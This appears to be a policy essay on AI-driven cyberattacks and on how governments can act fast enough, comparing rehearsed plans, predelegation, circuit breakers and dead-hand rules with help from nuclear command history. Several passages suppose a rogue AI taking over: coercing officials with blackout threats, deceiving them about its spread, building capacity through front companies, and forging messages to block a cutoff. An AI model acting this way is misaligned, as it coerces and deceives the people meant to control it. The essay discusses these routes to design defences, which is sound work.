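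In other respects, the test may understate what the models can do. AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. Better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could make the models faster. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks many real networks may be less secure than Zero Energy. He says it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. But he adds, in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

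Some evidence suggests that models are improving faster at breaking in than at hiding. Irregular, a company that tests AI security, reported in its September 2026 evaluation *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model had a perfect score on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score for evading detection was 52%, up from 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, although an attack on Zero Energy, a hardened network of a different design, has since succeeded. If models continue to be better at attacking than at evading detection, defenders would still detect many attacks early, and people would account for most of the delay in deciding how to respond.

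Officials may also lose a source of early warning. In July, the company that had built the models could detect the attack from its own logs and shut the models down. Haigh expects openly available models to match Astra's hacking abilities during 2027, since AISI has found that they lag four to six months behind the best models. Anyone can run an openly available model on their own computers, where no developer will see an alert.

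### Why taking control may take longer

Breaking into a company in five hours falls far short of taking over a country. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) reviews nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. One of the arguments for defenders is that attacks take time. He also considers whether cyber conflict moves at network speed in individual engagements but more slowly at the strategic level, and whether it remains tied to the physical world. He calls his assessments preliminary and finds no single answer to whether AI will favour attack or defence.

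The record so far suggests that large effects are slow and difficult to achieve. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a RAND paper, Sulmeyer (2026) observes that cyberattacks have rarely had broad and lasting effects on a country. Attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations, work within rules on secrecy and assemble enough experts. He expects AI to make cyberattacks more powerful mainly by easing the shortage of experts. That would help an attacker break into many systems at once, but it might help less with predicting what happens when those systems all fail together.

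A rogue AI would also have trouble surviving without people. Its processors need electricity, cooling and eventually replacement, and people run the power stations, deliver the fuel and make the chips. If the AI disabled the country's infrastructure in one night, it might cut off its own supplies, so it would first have to secure robots, loyal human helpers or a great many protected machines. That would require construction and transport, which are much slower than software.

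If a takeover would take a year, people could spend nine days on attribution, as in July, and another month arguing, and still be in time to prevent it, though far too late to save the hospitals. On this view, a fast attacker succeeds in individual attacks, but the human reserve determines whether it takes over.

The need for computing power does little to limit a single intrusion, since a typical successful run on Zero Energy cost less than a night in a good hotel. Computing power becomes a serious constraint when an AI tries to run thousands of copies for months, which takes specialised processors whose owners may notice the use. Stolen accounts and small data centres could hide part of it, but hiding would probably slow the AI down.

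An AI may not need its own power stations to defeat the reserve, though. It could leave people in charge of the physical world and make them afraid to act, for example by threatening a blackout if anyone tries to remove it. It could also mislead officials about how far it had spread, or persuade some of them that it was harmless. These methods need little construction and could work within days. But people could later change their minds, so the AI would have to keep them frightened or deceived for as long as it depended on their power stations.

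The attacker could also do the slow work first. A company that rents warehouses, buys generators and hires technicians looks much like any other company, even if an AI is giving the instructions. If nobody detects anything until the attack on the hospitals, the officials will have missed the year of preparation and will have only the remaining hours to respond.

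## Can people respond faster without handing the decision to machines?

In the example, the hospitals' officials needed 15 hours to cut off the scheduling supplier, but the intruder finished in 14. Officials could save time by settling some questions before an attack, or by letting subordinates or software act without them. Nuclear powers have considered or tried most of these arrangements since the 1950s, when it first became possible for a surprise attack to kill a country's leaders before they could give an order.

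### Always and never

The political scientist Feaver (2017) told a US Senate committee that an "always/never dilemma" is central to nuclear command. The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, even after a surprise attack, and must never go off by accident or without a proper order. Measures that help meet one demand often make the other harder to meet. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add a third demand, that civilians rather than soldiers keep control.

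A switch that cuts off the supplier raises the same problem. If five officials have to agree, a false alarm probably won't cause a cut, but the intruder may finish before all five can be reached. A single technician could cut the supplier off quickly, but could do so just as quickly by mistake.

The table applies five designs to the example. The hours are invented.

| Design | What it saves | Hours until action | Who decides during the attack |
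|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | Nothing | 15 | Senior officials |
| Rehearsed plan with standing authority | Attribution, and much of convening, deciding and executing | 7 | Senior officials |
| Predelegation | The same, and the rest of convening | 5.5 | A named duty officer |
| Circuit breaker | Nearly everything after detection | 1 | Nobody |
| Defenders that buy time | Nothing, but the intruder finishes later | 15 | Senior officials |
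| Rule for lost command | Convening and deciding, when nobody can be reached | 6 | Nobody |

The circuit breaker is quick partly because it only suspends the supplier's access to one hospital's backups for two hours, while the other designs end in a nationwide cut.

### Plans that officials have rehearsed

Standing authority means officials already have the legal power to order certain measures, so they don't need a court order or a new law during an attack. In a rehearsed plan for the hospitals, officials would have agreed beforehand to cut off the supplier without waiting to learn who was behind the intrusion, and the supplier's engineers would have practised closing the connections.

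Exercises suggest that preparing before a crisis would save time. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. At each session, fifteen to twenty officials played cabinet members while criminals carried out cyberattacks using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model backed by their own government. The officials had no agreed triggers for declaring a national crisis, so they spent time debating what was happening instead of responding. They also couldn't decide what to protect first, because they had no assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was. Smith and colleagues likewise found that participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises chose having a detailed plan before the crisis as one of their three priorities.

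Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study, found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They made these recommendations:

| Task | AI developers | Governments | Several parties together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Develop standard, reliable tests with researchers | Share more information and track computing resources | Agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it |
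| Escalation | Write clear escalation protocols and practise them regularly | Consider compulsory reporting of risks and incidents; protect whistleblowers and give them channels for disclosure | Coordinate across industries and countries |
| Containment | Prepare rapid and flexible measures | Strengthen the security of model weights and algorithms | Research containment, build safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) and improve safety culture |

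Protocols and practice would let people convene and decide faster. Compulsory reporting would speed up detection, at least for governments that now depend on a company choosing to tell them, as Australia did for weeks in 2026. None of these recommendations requires software to make the decision.

The missing thresholds could be graded warning levels, such as those in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*. Level 4 includes widespread incidents and evidence that an AI is strategically concealing what it does. At level 5, the means of control are fundamentally compromised and corrective measures don't work, so officials' powers would need to take effect at lower levels.

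Governments have begun planning for AI emergencies. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. CNAS (2025) finds that the American AI Action Plan does not fully settle who has authority to do what. For incidents that cross borders, Chatham House suggests that international organisations prepare protocols they can activate without waiting for states to agree. That would address a problem in the European exercises, where negotiations with other countries were too slow.

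Senior people still make the decisions under a plan like this, and they can depart from it. The main risk is that they use it against the wrong attack. Officials who have practised cutting off the supplier may do so when the intruder is coming through a stolen administrator's account, and then lose hours finding out why the deletions haven't stopped.

### Giving named officials the power in advance

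Predelegation authorizes subordinates in advance to act under stated conditions. The hospitals' authority might let its duty officer cut off the supplier if ten hospitals report the same intruder, the intruder is deleting backups, and no senior official answers within 15 minutes. A person still decides, though a more junior one with less information and nobody to consult.

President Eisenhower authorized some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if the United States or a major American force came under serious attack and there was no time or no way to reach him. His instructions, which Burr (2001) published in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, covered the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic, among others. The commanders' authority lapsed as soon as they could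 reach Eisenhower or his successor.

The limits on commanders' authority depended on how much harm a mistake could do. Documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, show that commanders could use nuclear weapons almost automatically against incoming bombers. In other cases they had to make "every effort" to consult the president, as long as doing so didn't endanger their command. If Soviet forces attacked American troops abroad, commanders could strike the attackers but could not automatically strike the Soviet Union.

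Feaver and Geers also find the case for predelegation much stronger for defensive weapons. An air-defence missile is useful for only a short time and would explode mainly over the United States and Canada, so a mistake would put less pressure on the other side to escalate. By analogy, predelegation suits cutting off a domestic supplier better than disabling servers in another country. But a defensive purpose doesn't make a mistake harmless. American war plans involved thousands of nuclear air-defence weapons, and the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) warns that predelegation made their deployment potentially dangerous.

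Eisenhower tightened the wording of the drafts so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation", and he didn't want commanders to pass it down without his specific approval. But communications between the Pacific and Washington failed so regularly that Admiral Harry Felt, the commander there, held the authority for part of every day. He passed it to the next level of command under similar conditions. Ordinary radio trouble therefore met a condition written for a nuclear war. The hospitals' duty officer could likewise gain the power to cut off the supplier because a senior official's phone had run out of battery.

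Predelegation can also be abused. Feaver and Geers point out that commanders who may have to act alone need everything required to give a valid order, so no lock can stop them, and they can make an unauthorised order look authorised to everyone below them. This is a particular problem for the hospitals because intruders specialise in stealing credentials, and anyone who stole the duty officer's credentials could order the cut. Requiring two officers in different places would help, but it would add some delay.

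Instructions written in advance can also be wrong about who attacked. In October 1968, President Johnson's advisers recommended changing a plan for what commanders should do if the president was dead or missing. In some situations, the plan called for all-out nuclear retaliation against both the Soviet Union and China, and the advisers wanted to let commanders respond against only one of them. The hospitals' duty officer should probably have no power to punish anyone, because a cut does much less harm than retaliation when no one knows who attacked.

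Feaver and Geers still see advantages in predelegation over the alternatives. It is cheap, and it gives a legal basis to orders that commanders might otherwise improvise. Passing the presidency down the line of succession could take too long in a nuclear war, and few of the successors would be ready to manage one. If command passed down the military ranks instead, several people could each believe they were in charge as communications failed and returned. A president can make predelegated authority as narrow as he likes and revoke it when communications return, although revoking it would be difficult in a fast-moving crisis.

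Arceneaux, of the University of Colorado, is more critical, arguing that states endanger stability when they let lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis. The historical record can't settle the disagreement. Parts of Eisenhower's instructions remain secret, and Feaver and Geers describe the public record as murky. The United States reportedly planned to revoke at least some of the arrangements in 1976, but unnamed sources in the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* said some still existed in 1998.

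### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker automatically interrupts a process at a fixed threshold and can be reset. American stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when a reading leaves its safe range. People choose the threshold beforehand and decide when to reset the breaker afterwards, but nobody makes a decision at the moment it trips.

Gruetzemacher would use circuit breakers for accidents, such as a chain reaction among AI systems that moves too fast for anyone to follow, and authorised escalation for adversaries. Separating the systems stops the chain reaction, and operators can then investigate and reconnect them. An adversary adapts instead of stopping, so Gruetzemacher wants people to respond in deliberate steps, with more senior people authorising the more severe ones. Each step would stay in place until they had verified that the threat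 was gone.

The hospitals' intruder is an adversary that could learn the breaker's threshold and delete files just slowly enough to stay below it, or trip the breaker on purpose to disrupt a hospital. Under Gruetzemacher's scheme, officials should therefore rely on escalation. But in the first hour they may not know whether they are facing an attack or a faulty update. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his distinction is underdeveloped and that he doesn't explain how to tell the two kinds of incident apart during detection. Briefly suspending backup access makes sense in either case, because it protects the backups while people find out which it is.

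He also wants breakers to fail safe, so that a tampered breaker disconnects the system. An intruder then can't quietly disable the protection, though anyone able to damage the breaker can cause an outage. Hospitals could accept this for their backups, which they can do without for an afternoon, but on the electricity supply the same rule would let a small act of sabotage cause a blackout.

### One false alarm every 14 months

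Suppose a trigger is wrong once in 10,000 checks, and the software checks it every hour. On average it misfires once every

10,000 hours ÷ 24 = 417 days,

or about 14 months. The chance of at least one misfire in a year is 1 − 0.9999⁸⁷⁶⁰, or about 58%.

This may be acceptable if the trigger only isolates one hospital's network for two hours. If each misfire cost 50,000 dollars, an invented figure, misfires would cost about 44,000 dollars a year. A breaker that prevented one 2-million-dollar attack every ten years would save 200,000 dollars a year, so it would be well worth having. Forty hospitals with separate breakers would have about 35 misfires a year, or one every ten days, which would give staff plenty of practice at resetting them.

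If the same trigger cut national power, the country would have an accidental blackout about every 14 months. If each blackout cost 10 billion dollars, an invented figure, the trigger would break even only if it also prevented a 10-billion-dollar disaster about every 14 months, and the deaths of hospital patients could not be reversed. This is why Gruetzemacher generally rules out circuit breakers for Class 2, his most drastic class of measures. He instead wants those measures to require very strong evidence and the highest political approval. He still lists international shutdowns among the breakers for the worst accidents, which is hard to reconcile with this rule.

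Engineers could try to make the trigger more accurate. To misfire only once in 1,000 years, a trigger that checks hourly could be wrong only once in 8.76 million checks. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 26 million checks without an error. Engineers could run that many in a simulation, but the result would hold only if the simulated nights resembled real ones, including those with attacks nobody has invented yet.

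Another remedy is to require two triggers to agree. If each is wrong once in 10,000 hourly checks and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong together once in 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years. But if 1% of one trigger's errors come from a cause that also makes the other wrong, such as a bad update, both are wrong together a hundred times as often, about once in a million hours, or 114 years.

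The need to respond faster makes these problems worse. A trigger checked every hour may be too slow against a fast intruder, but if engineers check it every minute with the same error rate per check, it misfires about once a week.

### Defenders that mainly buy time

Low-impact defenders could give officials longer to decide while leaving the decision with them. In the example, the defenders delay the intruder by 4 hours. If better defenders delayed it by 6, the intruder would need 16 hours, and even unprepared officials would finish with an hour to spare. Officials with a rehearsed plan, who need only 7 hours, would have 9 left over and could use some of that time to check the evidence.

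The Soviet Union gave its leaders more time in a similar way. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that Soviet planners considered launching missiles on the first warning of an attack, but chose to strengthen their silos and command system so that they could retaliate afterwards. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Leaders who expected those launchers to survive had less reason to act on an uncertain alarm.

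Some American specialists want the United States to rely more on this approach. In *Loose Cannons* (2020), Blair, a former missile launch officer, proposes giving up launching on warning and building a command system that could endure an attack. An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2019) proposes letting the president "decide-under-attack". The response would go ahead after a delay of a few hours, so that the president could cancel it if the attack turned out not to be real. Eisenhower's instructions contained a hint of the same idea, since the commander had to warn his bomber crews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets (Office of the Historian, *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*).

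Officials could make a network cut recallable too. They could order the supplier's engineers to prepare the cut while analysts were still checking the reports, and cancel the order if the reports were wrong. In the unprepared case, the 2 hours of executing would then overlap with the 3 hours of deciding, which would reduce the total to 13 hours and let the officials act in time without anyone deciding faster.

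Slowing an intruder to give officials more time can lead to different mistakes. The defenders may isolate machines that doctors need, and a long delay can do as much harm as a brief outage. Officials may also use the extra hours to put off an unpleasant decision. The defenders can slow only an intruder they have noticed.

### If nobody can be reached

The most extreme design automatically triggers a drastic response if the people in command can no longer respond. In the hospital example, a rule might cut off the supplier when ten hospitals report deletions and the senior officials and their deputies have all failed to answer for two hours.

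The best-known example is the Soviet system Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand". Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) describe it in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, drawing on interviews with former Soviet officers. Once someone activated it in a crisis, sensors for light, radiation, shaking and pressure would look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If they detected one, the system would check whether it could still communicate with the General Staff. If no order to halt arrived within a period reported as 15 minutes to an hour, launch authority would pass to duty officers in an underground bunker. The officers could then launch rockets that would transmit launch codes to missile silos while flying overhead.

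The sources disagree about how automatic Perimeter was, and some former officials said the Dead Hand was never put into service. Podvig confirms that the rockets existed, but says it isn't known how much freedom the officers in the reserve command post had. Soviet documents show that planners in the 1980s discussed a fully automatic mode, to be switched on in a dangerous period after warning the adversary. According to Podvig, the same documents show that the idea lacked support among the leaders and that the system never operated this way. If he is right, Perimeter was a form of predelegation in which machines established the conditions and people made the decision.

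The United States had a comparable rocket system for sending orders, which also needed an active human decision, according to The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger*. There is therefore no confirmed case of a government leaving nuclear retaliation entirely to a machine.

Perimeter may even have made Soviet leaders more patient. Horowitz and colleagues report that it was meant to relieve the pressure on them to launch before an attack destroyed their missiles. They could wait, because someone would retaliate even if they died. This purpose may explain why they kept the system secret, which would have made little sense if it were meant to frighten the Americans. A rule for lost command could similarly let the hospitals' officials take longer over an ambiguous alarm, if they trusted the rule.

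Gruetzemacher generally rejects circuit breakers for the most drastic measures, but he thinks breakers with extreme thresholds may be useful if an incident has destroyed people's ability to contain it. He suggests that there may need to be a protocol that defaults to a shutdown without further orders if the people in charge of the infrastructure controls can't be coordinated with.

The exception is much easier to exploit in a computer network than in a nuclear war. An enemy can't easily fake the flash, shock and radiation of a nuclear explosion, but an intruder can forge reports of deletions and jam telephones. A terrorist group that wanted the hospitals cut off could create the required silence. A rogue AI that wanted to prevent the cut could send a false message each hour saying that the officials were alive and still deciding. Copying Perimeter more closely would help. After two hours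 of silence, authority to cut off the supplier could pass to an engineer in a guarded building with a separate telephone line and paper instructions. That would add some delay, but the attacker would have to deceive a person as well as a program.

### Does faster automation prevent defeat or cause accidents?

The argument for automation is that an attack may be over before anyone can decide how to respond. Gruetzemacher notes that some losses of control could happen faster than human decision cycles. If an intruder can delete every backup in ten minutes, rehearsal and predelegation won't save the backups, and requiring a person to approve each step guarantees defeat. A 2015 Naval War College paper cited by Feaver and Geers makes a milder argument, that American cyber forces should decentralise their command because cyber conflict changes so rapidly. That would help people act faster without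 replacing them.

The opposing argument is that automatic retaliation can turn an accident into a war. Feaver and Geers compare it to the mobilisations of 1914, when one country's preparations set off another's. Horowitz and colleagues call the underlying problem tight coupling, where one action leads directly to the next and leaves people no chance to intervene. Suppose a faulty update makes one country's software cut its links to a neighbour. The neighbour's software treats the lost contact as the start of an attack and disables servers in the first country, whose software then responds to a real attack. The two governments are now in a conflict neither chose, even though each program followed its rules.

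The need for speed and the danger of war mostly arise from different actions. Speed matters most in protecting the backups, which a hospital can do by disconnecting them for two hours, without touching anyone else's computers. The danger of war comes from acting on other people's systems, where a delay of some hours usually does less harm. The hard cases are drastic measures that work only if they are immediate, such as closing a data centre while an AI is copying itself out. In such cases, people have to accept either some false shutdowns or some escaped AIs.

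However, governments may not base the decision to automate on its risks. Horowitz and colleagues expect states to accept more dangerous automation when they fear losing their ability to retaliate. A national authority that has just lost to a fast intruder will be under pressure to automate, even if its triggers are no more reliable than before.

### Does an official with ten seconds decide anything?

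A common compromise is to let software recommend a drastic response but require a person to approve it. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, had to make this kind of judgment on 26 September 1983. A satellite warning system indicated, with its highest level of confidence, that the United States had launched missiles (five, according to Horowitz and colleagues). Petrov's screen flashed "launch" and "missile strike". He later said that he had "a funny feeling in my gut" and put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. He correctly reported a malfunction to his superiors.

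Podvig's description of Soviet procedure gives reason to doubt that as much depended on Petrov as in the standard account, which credits him with preventing a nuclear war. If Petrov had believed the alarm, other command centres might still have evaluated it, and the leaders would have held a conference call. They could then have issued a preliminary command, which made a launch possible without ordering one. The General Staff would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before a launch order. Still, Podvig accepts that such an alarm could have started the chain of decisions leading to a strike, and Petrov's alarm came in an extremely tense autumn.

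It is also unclear what to learn from a false alarm that somebody caught. Petrov's night can count as evidence that the safeguards worked or that they nearly failed. Scott Sagan, a scholar of nuclear accidents, called this problem "the catch 22 of close calls", according to a Hudson Institute report.

Other operators have trusted their machines too much. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft. Horowitz and colleagues stress that people made the final decision to fire both times. Army investigators blamed automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine instead of using one's own judgement, and found a culture of "trusting the system without question". In flight simulators, people with a very good but imperfect automated system missed problems that it didn't point out, and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training.

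Mistrust can be just as harmful. Horowitz and colleagues cite experiments in which people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing each make mistakes. An official who has seen several false alarms may dismiss a real one.

Suppose the trigger with one false alarm every 14 months now needs an official's approval, and a real attack of this kind comes once in 20 years. The official will see about 17 false alarms for every real attack. If the official approves them all, the rate of mistaken cuts doesn't change. Rejecting nine in ten false alarms reduces it to one every 11 to 12 years, which is a large improvement if the official would also recognise the real attack.

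In ten seconds, an official can press a button but can hardly telephone a hospital to ask whether its files are disappearing. Officials need some evidence that didn't come from the alarm, time to look at it, and the freedom to refuse without ruining their careers if they are to make their own decision. The wording on the display also matters. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that Petrov's system would have encouraged less automation bias if it had reported a "flash", which is what the satellite had measured, instead of a missile strike. The hospitals' screen could similarly show that ten defenders had reported deletions and leave the official to judge whether the country was under attack.

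The default when the official doesn't answer is just as important. If silence means no cut, an attacker gains by keeping the official busy. If silence means a cut, the official has only a veto. OpenAI has a similar rule for its staff, who must pause suspicious activity unless they show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That default is reasonable for pausing a test, but if it applied to cutting national power, one missed telephone call could cause a blackout.

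The national authority could mix false alarms into its officials' drills and count how many they reject. This would show how much the officials actually decide. If they approve nearly all the false alarms, the authority should treat the switch as automatic and let it control only what an automatic trigger could safely control.
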